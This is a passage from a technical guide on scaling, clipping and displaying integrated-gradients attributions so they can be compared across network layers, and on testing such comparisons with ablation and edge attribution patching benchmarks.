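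### From a number to a colour

For a colour image, the software first has to combine each pixel's three attributions into one. Suppose a pixel has attributions of 3, −2 and 0 for red, green and blue. Their sum is 1, their mean is 0.33, their largest value is 3 and their root mean square is 2.1. Only the sum preserves the layer's total. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, warn that some ways of combining the channels, including the root mean square, also lose the sign.

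The software then keeps the signed values, takes their absolute values, or discards either the positive or the negative ones. It chooses a limit, clips any values beyond it, divides all the values by the limit and looks up each result in a colour map. Some displays also lay the colours over the image.

Signed attributions need a colour map with a neutral colour at zero and limits equally far above and below it. By default, the Python library Zennit stretches the colour map from each picture's minimum to its maximum, according to Zennit's *Visualizing Results*. In the small network, $x_1$'s attribution of 2 and $h_2$'s attribution of −2 would then get the same colour, because each is the lowest value in its layer. Users can avoid this by passing their own limits.

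### What Captum does by default

Captum draws image attributions with the function `visualize_image_attr`, which sums over colour channels and takes absolute values by default. The setting `outlier_perc`, which defaults to 2, controls clipping. At that default, the function sorts the absolute values from smallest to largest and finds the value at which their running sum reaches 98% of the total. It divides the map by this value and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Seldon documents the same rule and default for Alibi.

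For the small network's inputs, the running sum is 2 after the first value and 7 after the second. It passes 98% of the total at the second value, which is 5, so the limit is 5. At the hidden layer, the limit is 9. Captum would therefore draw the inputs at 0.4 and 1 and the hidden units at 1 and 0.22, and the plot would not show that $h_2$ lowers the target.

The 2% is a share of the total attribution, and a 2% share of the pixels can give a very different limit. Suppose 99 pixels have attributions of 1 and one pixel has 100. The running sum reaches 98% of the total, 199, only at the last pixel, so the limit is 100 and the other pixels appear at 0.01. SignXAI, another library, clips at the 99th percentile of the pixels' absolute values. Its limit here is 1.99, so the other pixels appear at 0.50.

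Every call to Captum's function computes its own limit, and no argument lets the user supply one. Setting `outlier_perc` to 0 only moves the limit to the map's own maximum, and it can cause an error. For the small network's inputs, the total is 7, but the code would search for a running sum that reaches $7 \times 0.01 \times 100$, which comes out slightly above 7 in double precision, so no running sum would qualify. The companion function `visualize_image_attr_multiple` draws one attribution map in several styles, so it doesn't put different layers on a common scale either.

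Captum's optional colour bar shows the scaled values, so when signs are kept, it runs from −1 to 1 whether the limit is 5 or 9. The function warns when a limit is below 0.00001, but not when two panels have different limits.

To get a common scale, the analyst can sum the colour channels and pass shared limits to matplotlib, the plotting library that Captum uses:

```python
L = max(abs(m).max() for m in maps)
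for ax, m in zip(axes, maps):
    image = ax.imshow(m, cmap="RdBu", vmin=-L, vmax=L)
fig.colorbar(image, ax=axes, label="logits")
```

Captum's text display doesn't rescale attributions. It gives every word with an attribution beyond ±1 the full colour, so words with attributions of 2, 5 and 9 would look equally green. Dividing the attributions from all layers by the same limit beforehand fixes this. Red and green still don't match exactly, because full green has a lightness of 50% and full red has 60%.

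### How much to clip

A scale that extends to the largest value can leave most of a map invisible. When Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues drew attributions for the fireboat photograph in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019), only about 500 pixels, those with the largest attributions, were visible. They held 7.7% of the total absolute attribution. In images of about a million pixels, the researchers found that around 150,000 would have to be visible to show 80% of the total.

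"Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions" describes a conflict between two principles. Graphical integrity means that a feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright, while coverage means that a large fraction of the important features should be visible. In the paper's fireboat map, the top-ranked pixels that together account for 75% of the total positive attribution have values that differ by a factor of up to about 25. If the largest has a brightness of 255, the smallest has about 10 and looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio to 5 and raises the smallest attribution's brightness to about 50, which is visible, but it also makes the top 1% of pixels look the same.

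Captum's default would clip far fewer pixels in a map like this than clipping at the 99th percentile, which affects about 10,000 pixels in a million-pixel image. The default clips the top 2% of the attribution. If the top 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the attribution, that 2% lies in at most 130 pixels.

Viewers sometimes prefer less clipping. Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare clipped and unclipped attribution maps for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Two doctors judged each image. The clipped version capped values at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. On 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped version by about two to one. The unclipped maps more often missed important features, while the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show which version leads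 to better diagnoses. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the amount of clipping with a slider.

Researchers also disagree about whether each map should have its own limit. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) divides each map by its own 99th percentile to make subjects and methods easier to compare. Tětková and colleagues, who studied networks that detect damaged grain, instead recommend a single limit for a set of maps from one method, preferably the 99th percentile over the set, so that differences in magnitude between maps stay visible.

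Their advice concerns input maps for different images and needs changing for layers of different sizes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel attributions, while a hidden map may have only 7 by 7, or 49. The top 1% of the pooled values is about 500 values, which could include all 49 from the hidden map. The whole hidden panel would then appear at full strength. It's safer to compute the percentile for each layer and use the largest result as the shared limit.

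### Keeping the signs

Taking absolute values can make attribution maps from very different networks look alike. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of the Inception v3 image classifier with random ones, starting at the output and working down. The IG maps still looked like the originals, and a bird's shape remained recognisable after they randomised several blocks. The rank correlation of absolute values also showed this similarity, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They found that when a method multiplies gradients by the input, the structure of the input can dominate the map.

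They scaled all their maps to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge in a footnote that this hides the sum of the IG attributions, but they argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures. That is reasonable for their question, but comparing layers requires the magnitudes that this scaling removes.

Absolute values can help when only the location of the evidence matters. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether attributions highlight a trigger planted in the image. All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and scales every map to the range from 0 to 1 so that its metrics depend only on spatial distribution.

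Another common choice is to drop the negative values. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that negative pixels often lie beside positive ones along an edge, where they add clutter and little information. But sometimes a whole feature counts against the predicted class. They recommend first showing both signs in different colours, and hiding the negative values only if they prove mostly redundant. Hiding them also makes the layers' totals disagree. For the small network, the totals would be 7 and 9.

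### Laying attributions over the image

Captum's blended display draws the heat map at 50% opacity over a greyscale copy of the image. An attribution of zero, which is white in the signed colour map, looks white over a bright pixel and grey over a black one. Colours no longer match the colour bar, so this display is poorly suited to comparing attribution values.

A mask multiplies the image by the scaled attributions, so unimportant regions go dark. The 2017 post on Unofficial Google Data Science used attributions as a "soft" window in this way. A mask can't show whether an attribution is positive or negative, and a black pixel stays black whatever its attribution.

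Sundararajan and colleagues propose outlines instead. They threshold the attributions, group neighbouring pixels whose attributions are still nonzero, keep the groups with the largest totals and draw only their borders, so the image stays visible. On 51 images, the ophthalmologists preferred outlines to the clipped heat maps by about two to one. When they didn't, it was usually because the outlines had missed an important feature.

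The choice of display also affects whether people think a network has found the right object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people the same kind of map as a mask, as contours or as a heat map, and found that the type of display significantly affected whether people thought the map matched an object in the image. People were more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, and favoured maps whose values were close to all-or-nothing. Heavy clipping enlarges the bright area and makes a map more all-or-nothing. A layer that is clipped more than another may therefore seem to locate the object better, although the study didn't test layers.

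### What a published recipe preserves

Published pictures often combine several of these steps. *LibraGrad* (2024), which explains vision transformers, removes negative values, divides by the 99th percentile, enlarges the map and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Melander and colleagues use more steps for their pictures of contribution modes.

Suppose a mode contains both hidden units of the small network. Feature $x_1$ contributes 6 through $h_1$ and −4 through $h_2$, and $x_2$ contributes 3 and 2, so their input attributions are 2 and 5. Melander and colleagues discard negative contributions before adding over channels, so $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 5. This first step of the recipe reverses the order of the two features.

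The table shows what happens to these values when the two features are treated as pixels in a larger grey image whose other pixels have zero attribution. It leaves out the median filter, whose effect on the two pixels depends on their neighbours.

| Step | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Comparison that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep positive contributions, then add | 6, 5 | Amounts of positive evidence, but not net effects |
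| Average over colour channels | 6, 5 | Ratios between maps with the same number of colour channels |
| Median filter of size 4 | – | Broad regions, but not isolated pixels or exact totals |
| Scale to the range 0 to 1 | 1, 0.83 | Ratios within one map |
| Multiply by 7 and clip at 1 | 1, 1 | Order among weak pixels, and which pixels exceed 1/7 of the maximum |
| Use as a mask on the image | – | Approximate location |

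For a colour image, averaging attributions over the three channels divides each pixel's sum by three. If the analyst sums the hidden layer's attributions over channels instead, that layer will look three times too strong next to the input. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so it removes a single bright pixel on a dark background.

The contrast factor has the largest effect on brightness. Any pixel above 1/7 (about 14%) of the map's maximum appears at full strength, so if the maximum is 100, attributions of 15 and 100 look identical. Melander and colleagues then multiply the mask by an image normalised to zero mean, so a pixel of average colour looks much the same whatever its mask value. The pictures can still show what a mode responds to, but not which mode or layer contributes more.

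### A layout for comparing layers

A figure with two rows can show both amounts and patterns. The top row has one panel per layer, with shared colour limits centred on zero and one colour bar in the target's units. The bottom row, labelled "scaled separately", repeats the maps with separate limits and a colour bar for each panel. Beside each panel, the analyst prints the net total, the absolute total and the clipped fraction.

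The clipped fraction is the part of the absolute total that lies beyond the limits. For attributions $a_j$ and limits $-L$ and $L$,

$$\text{clipped fraction} = \frac{\sum_j \max(|a_j| - L,\,0)}{\sum_j |a_j|} .$$

With limits of −5 and 5, $h_1$ would lose 4 of its 9, so the hidden layer's clipped fraction would be 4/11, or 36%. With limits of −9 and 9, the small network's figure would contain these values:

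| | Input layer | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour strength, shared limits | 0.22, 0.56 | 1, −0.22 |
| Colour strength, separate limits | 0.40, 1 | 1, −0.22 |
| Net total | 7 | 7 |
| Absolute total | 7 | 11 |
| Clipped fraction | 0% | 0% |

The totals should be computed from the attributions before any smoothing, clipping or enlargement. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend labelling each picture with the class, the prediction score and the signs shown. Blue and red work better than Captum's default of green and red, which some colour-blind readers can't tell apart. The original image can go in its own panel or under outlines. If a hidden layer has no spatial arrangement, a bar chart with a shared vertical axis is easier to read than colours.

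### When the input panel is blank

Shared limits often fail when the layers have very different numbers of cells. In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 image whose logit rises by 10, the average attribution is 0.0002 per pixel. In a 7 by 7 hidden map summed over channels, it is 0.2 per position, or 1,024 times as much. A colour map with 256 colours between $-L$ and $L$ has steps of $L/128$, so a typical pixel would look almost the same as zero. The fireboat figures suggest, as a rough rule, that values below about 1/25 of the limit are hard to see, while values of about 1/5 are visible.

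The best remedy is to sum the input attributions over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. This gives a 7 by 7 input map with the same average as the hidden map and keeps the net total at 10. Positive and negative attributions may cancel within a block, so the analyst should also print the sum of the absolute attributions before they are combined into blocks. As with enlarged hidden maps, a block and the hidden position over it don't necessarily contain the same evidence.

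If fine detail matters, the full pixel map can stay in the second row, with a note such as "colours 800 times stronger than in the top row". A symmetric logarithmic scale can show both layers with the same limits and keep the attributions' signs. But a pixel with a tenth of another's attribution may then look more than half as strong, so the colour bar needs clearly marked values.

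## Testing a comparison by intervening on the network

Ablation tests attributions against the network's behaviour, whereas the earlier checks compared them with one another or with the change in the target. The analyst sets some units to their baseline activations, leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, runs the later layers and measures how far the target falls. If attributions predict these falls well at one layer and badly at another, comparing individual attributions across the two layers can be misleading, even when the attributions at each layer sum to the change in the target.

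### Why attributions and ablations can disagree

In the small network with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the target is 7. Resetting units to their baseline values has these effects:

| Units reset | Target afterwards | Fall in target | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| $h_1$ | −2 | 9 | 9 |
| $h_2$ | 9 | −2 | −2 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | 7 | 7 |

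Resetting a whole layer returns the target to its baseline value, so the target falls by the layer's total attribution. The fall also equals a hidden unit's attribution when that unit is reset alone, because the target is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The two differ for feature $x_1$. Resetting it moves the input to (0, 1), where $x_1 - x_2$ is negative and the ReLU sets $h_2$ to zero. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) never enters that region, so the IG attribution doesn't reflect the network's behavior there.

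When each input feature is moved to its baseline alone, the falls in output sum to 9. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 7, so no complete method could match both falls. Shrikumar and colleagues note the same limit for hidden layers, where the attributions sum to the effect of ablating all the neurons, but those of a subset don't necessarily sum to the effect of ablating that subset. IG does match a single feature's fall if only that feature differs from the baseline. With the baseline (0, 1), $x_1$ gets 4, which is its fall in the table.

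The excess of 2 comes from an interaction, because the effect of resetting $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_2$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes such effects with a Taylor expansion. If components $i$ and $j$ change together by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the target's change includes a term $\delta_i^{\mathsf T} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ contains the target's mixed second derivatives with respect to the two components. Scores for single components omit these terms, whose number grows with the square of the number of components.

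To gauge the interactions, the analyst can also start from the baseline activations and set only the chosen units to their actual values. This raises the small network's target by 2 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, compared with falls of 4 and 5 when intervening in the other direction. When the two measurements differ this much, one number is not enough to describe the feature's effect.

A mismatch can also arise without either result being wrong, because ablation compares only the end states, while conductance adds up the unit's contribution along the path between them. In the earlier example with $h_1 = x(1 - x)$, the unit has the same activation at the baseline and the input, so resetting it does nothing, yet its conductance is −1/6.

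### A fair protocol for two layers

Removing the same percentage of units from each layer isn't a fair test. One per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 500 pixels, and one per cent of 2,048 channels is about 20 channels, and these sets may hold very different shares of the attribution. It's better to remove the same amount of attribution:

1. Use the same target and baseline for both layers. Reset every unit in each layer and check that the target returns to its baseline value.
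2. In each layer, take units from the highest attribution downwards until their attributions sum to a chosen share of the target's change, such as 50%.
3. Reset these units together and record how far the target falls.
4. Reset the same number of randomly chosen units, and repeat this with several random draws.
5. Repeat the test with other shares and other examples.

Suppose a logit rises by 10, and the attributions of a group of 900 pixels sum to 5, as do those of a group of 12 channels. Resetting the channels lowers the logit by 4.6, compared with 0.3 for 12 random channels. Resetting the pixels lowers it by 2.1, compared with 1.8 for 900 random pixels. The channel attributions predicted the effect well, but resetting the chosen pixels had little more effect than resetting random ones. The test therefore contradicts the conclusion, based on attributions alone, that the two groups are equally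 important.

Random units often change less between baseline and input than the top-ranked units do, so a stricter control draws random units whose total change in activation is similar to theirs. Resetting the units with the most negative attributions is also a useful test, because the target should then rise.

### The first tests, from 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet validation images. For each image they took the 10 filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and recorded the fall in the logit of the predicted class. They repeated this with three other measures. In a separate test, they used each measure to select a few filters important for a class, then trained classifiers on those filters alone.

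| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy, 5 filters | Accuracy, 10 filters | Accuracy, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |

Gradient times activation had the highest correlation with ablation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues say the test artificially favours it, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. The test probably also favoured it because they removed each filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes its output zero, whereas conductance measures the change from the activation that the baseline image produces. In the earlier example $F = 2h$, where $h$ rises from 1 to 4, switching the unit off lowers $F$ by 8, which equals gradient times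 activation, but the unit's conductance is 6.

The four correlations also seem to cover different filters, since each measure has its own top 10. And correlation doesn't detect scaling errors, so attributions that were all double their correct values would still give a correlation of 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues then removed filters in order of conductance until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average and at most 16, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10. When they removed the 10 filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 images. They don't report these counts for gradient times activation or for random filters, so it's hard to tell how much of the result is specific to conductance.

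The classifier test used four groups of five ImageNet labels, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per label. With five filters, conductance led clearly, beating gradient times activation by 12 percentage points. With 20 filters, that lead shrank to about 3 points. This test doesn't intervene on the network, and a filter can predict a class well even if the network makes little use of it.

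Shrikumar and colleagues ran an ablation test closer to the protocol above, on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Their target was the top class's logit minus the average logit, and their baseline was a black image. In each of two convolutional layers they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them together to their baseline activations and compared the fall with the sum of the neurons' attributions. The mean absolute errors were:

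| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, simpler rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Using 10 times as many steps didn't reduce conductance's error, so approximating the integral with a sum didn't cause it. DeepLIFT did better only with its default settings, which include a rule for cases where both IG and DeepLIFT's simpler rule fail.

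The errors at the two layers are not directly comparable as measures of conductance's accuracy, because they are in the target's units and resetting 10% of one layer may change the target much more than resetting 10% of another. For example, an error of 458 would be 23% of a fall of 2,000, while the second layer's smaller error of 256 would be 51% of a fall of 500. The two sets of neurons may also have held different shares of their layers' attribution. Comparing the layers would require equal shares and errors expressed as fractions of the same change.

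### Ablating and preserving channels

Melander and colleagues used ablation to test the contribution modes described earlier, which are groups of channels whose attributions tend to be large on the same images. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found the mode most correlated with the class in ResNet-50. They either removed the mode's top channels or kept only those channels, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random.

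For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels with modes learned from attributions than with modes learned from activations. The approach also worked for broader categories. For example, removing "dog" channels in layers 12 to 15 stopped the network from classifying dogs.

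These results show that attributions locate important channels better than activations do. The experiment didn't compare different hidden-layer versions of IG, so we can't tell from it which version is best.

Ablation results are also weak evidence about differences between layers. Melander and colleagues found that ablation became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, and suggested that the network may represent meaning differently from that depth on. But they removed the same percentages of channels at every depth, and attributions were more concentrated in later layers, so the channels removed there would have held a larger share of the attribution. That could explain part of the jump.

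The experiment on the vision transformer ViT-B used six trials per layer, each with 10 random target classes, and removed between 1% and 99% of the channels. Selecting channels by attribution again worked better than by activation, especially late in the residual stream. In the deeper half of the model, removing a class's most active residual-stream channels hurt other classes more than the class itself.

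The effects were weaker in the MLPs and weakest in the attention layers. Because of the skip connections, removing a whole MLP or attention layer causes a drop of about 10%, and the effects in these layers can't exceed that. In the last few blocks, the effect in the attention layers reached roughly half of that limit. A raw score from an MLP therefore can't be compared with one from the residual stream, where removing everything destroys the prediction.

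### Edge attribution patching

Most recent tests of IG inside networks use language models and score the connections between components, called edges, instead of single units. An edge runs from one component's output, such as an attention head's, to a later component's input. The exact test is activation patching, which replaces the signal on an edge with its value on a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with a different name. This is ablation with the counterfactual input as the baseline. It requires a separate run for every edge.

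Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the actual and counterfactual inputs, $a_v$ is the input of $v$, and $m$ is the target. Like gradient times input, this estimate can be too low where the target has levelled off. The IG version, EAP-IG, reduces the problem, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

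There are two ways to choose the points. EAP-IG-inputs moves the word embeddings along a straight line and runs the network to get the activations at each point. EAP-IG-activations moves each layer's activations along a straight line instead, one layer at a time, so a model with 30 layers takes about 30 times as many runs. The activations version corresponds to straight-path layer IG, and the inputs version to IG-inputs, which follows the same path as conductance but doesn't satisfy completeness.

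### What the benchmark found

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares the two versions on four models and four kinds of task. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with the right name. The other tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC).

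For each method they kept the highest-scoring edges as a circuit, set all other edges to their counterfactual values, and computed the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

An $f$ of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's full behaviour. They measured $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computed two scores. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of $f$ and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

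CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components with negative effects can outperform the full model. In the small network, keeping $h_1$ and resetting $h_2$ gives $f = 9/7$. CMD is better suited to accounting for the prediction because it also counts overshooting as an error.

| Task and model | CMD, inputs | CMD, activations | CPR, inputs | CPR, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
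| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
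| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average on both scores. It is clearly better on CPR, where it wins nine of the eleven comparisons and loses one. On CMD, the activations version wins four, the inputs version wins three, and four are ties. The inputs version has the better average CMD, 0.07 against 0.09, only because of Llama on the two sets of science questions. The activations version also did better on a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 against 0.71 (1 would be perfect).

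Both versions are far better than random circuits, which average a CMD of about 0.72. Even a single gradient averages about 0.08, so most of the improvement over random circuits comes from using gradients at all. The scores also give little weight to small circuits, because the area is measured on a linear scale and circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of each score.

The benchmark is relevant to comparisons across layers because it ranks edges from all depths in one list. If a method systematically overrated early layers, its circuits would include too many early edges and recover less of the model's behaviour. But the result depends only on the order of the attributions, so a good result doesn't show that an edge with twice the attribution has twice the effect.

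Exact activation patching didn't always score best either. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen, where the two IG versions scored 0.01 and 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Matching single ablations perfectly is therefore not enough to find the best set of edges.

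### Follow-up tests from 2026

The benchmark didn't include conductance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced the EAP-IG-inputs formula with conductance, which takes the same amount of compute. They prove that if the target is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in order of their ablation effects, while the EAP-IG formula may not.

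For example, let the target be $y_1^2 + 0.9\,y_2$ with $y_1 = x^2$ and $y_2 = x$, and move $x$ from 0 to 1. Resetting $y_1$ lowers the target by 1 and resetting $y_2$ lowers it by 0.9, and conductance gives these same values. The EAP-IG formula multiplies each unit's change by its average gradient, which gives 2/3 for $y_1$ and 0.9 for $y_2$, so it ranks the two units in the opposite order.

The theorem isn't a reason to prefer conductance to straight-path layer IG, which also gives 1 and 0.9 here. It also assumes that branches don't interact. Wu and colleagues argue that the theorem is still relevant to transformers because the residual stream is a sum. But later layers process that sum nonlinearly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to most targets.

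Experiments on four GPT-2 and Pythia models measured how much circuits overlapped across four samples of 1,000 prompts. Circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG and were comparably faithful. Conductance therefore had an advantage in stability across samples but not in predicting the model's behaviour.

A more elaborate integration path doesn't necessarily help. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-IG with EAP-GP, a variant that uses other paths to avoid flat regions. On IOI, the area under the faithfulness curve for an ordinary model was 0.87 with EAP-IG and −0.97 with EAP-GP. For an adversarially trained model, it was 0.60 with EAP-IG and −0.70 with EAP-GP. EAP-IG still did better when the researchers required every circuit to be connected.

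Two other projects adapted the benchmark. Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark's IG baselines with a different rule for propagating gradients and report that the rule works well for edges between large modules. *Matryoshka attribution* extended the benchmark to single MLP neurons and sparse-autoencoder features, and retuned IG for the comparison instead of reusing the published scores.

Zhang and Wang measured the accuracy of the values, not just their order. They moved one component's activation at a time along a straight line to its counterfactual value and compared the integrated gradient with the exact patching effect. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. On IOI, using IG with 10 steps instead of a single gradient reduced the error from 18.1% to 3.3% for GPT-2 and from 14.8% to 3.2%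 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

For Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 22.3% to 17.3%, and it was 18.8% with about 40 steps. Exact integration along a single component's path should give the patching effect with no error, so the persistent error suggests that the estimate and the exact patch changed the network in slightly different ways. Before blaming an attribution method for a mismatch, an analyst should therefore check that both calculations use the same positions, replacement values and target.

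### States the network never meets

The main objection to ablation is that it can put the network in a state that no input produces. Ablating $h_1$ in the small network does this if the inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is never larger than $x_1 + x_2$, so $h_2$ can't exceed $h_1$. Resetting $h_1$ to 0 while $h_2$ stays at 1 breaks that limit. The target falls by 9, which matches the attribution, but it falls to −2, a value that no such input can produce.

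A common way to address this objection is to replace activations only with values that the units actually take. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that defend counterfactual inputs for this reason, in contrast to adding noise or inserting constants. This only partly answers the objection, because in the example the units do take both 0 and 1, and only the combination is impossible.

Random controls address the problem more directly. If an unusual state were enough to break the prediction, resetting random units with a similar change in activation should break it too. The analyst can also change the replacement value, for example by using the average activation instead of the baseline one, and check whether the conclusion still holds. In the benchmark, circuits found with counterfactual values mostly scored better than those found with averages, but the evaluation also used counterfactual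 values, so this doesn't show that they are better in general.

Another option is to intervene only at the input. Replacing a word or covering part of an image always produces hidden activations that the network can reach, though the input may look unnatural. But such a change usually affects many hidden units at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one unit.

The same objection applies to straight-path layer IG but not to conductance, whose path contains only activations that inputs on the line produce. An ablation can therefore disagree with conductance because it tests a state that is not on the path. When the two disagree, conductance is a poor guide to the effect of removing the unit, but it may still correctly describe how the target changed along the path.

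### Results that would count against a comparison

A claim about two layers is testable only if the analyst says beforehand which result would contradict it:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Both layers account for the whole change in the target | Resetting every unit in one layer doesn't return the target to its baseline value |
| A hidden channel has a larger effect than a group of pixels | Resetting the pixels lowers the target more than resetting the channel |
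| The prediction depends on fewer units at the hidden layer | Halving the target's change takes as many units there as at the input, or more |
| A hidden unit lowers the target, while a feature raises it | Resetting the unit lowers the target, or resetting the feature raises it |
| A hidden unit gets its evidence from a certain image region | Resetting that region barely changes the unit's activation |
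| The top-ranked units in both layers are important | Random units with similar changes in activation lower the target just as much |

In the small network, the attributions of 9 for $h_1$ and 5 for $x_2$ suggest that $h_1$ has the larger effect. The interventions agree, since resetting $h_1$ lowers the target by 9 and resetting $x_2$ lowers it by 5. The attributions of 2 for $x_1$ and −2 for $h_2$ suggest effects of equal size in opposite directions. The directions are right, but resetting $x_1$ lowers the target by 4 and resetting $h_2$ raises it by only 2.

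With real data, a prediction may succeed or fail on a single example by chance. Dividing by a very small change can also make a good circuit appear very inaccurate. On one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with 31 edges missed the full behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. They attribute such extreme values to predictions that barely change between the two inputs.

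Averages can also hide differences between sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for the same grammar task whose circuits shared almost no edges. A comparison between layers that passes the test on one template could therefore fail on another, so the analyst should repeat the test on several templates before claiming that the comparison holds for the task.
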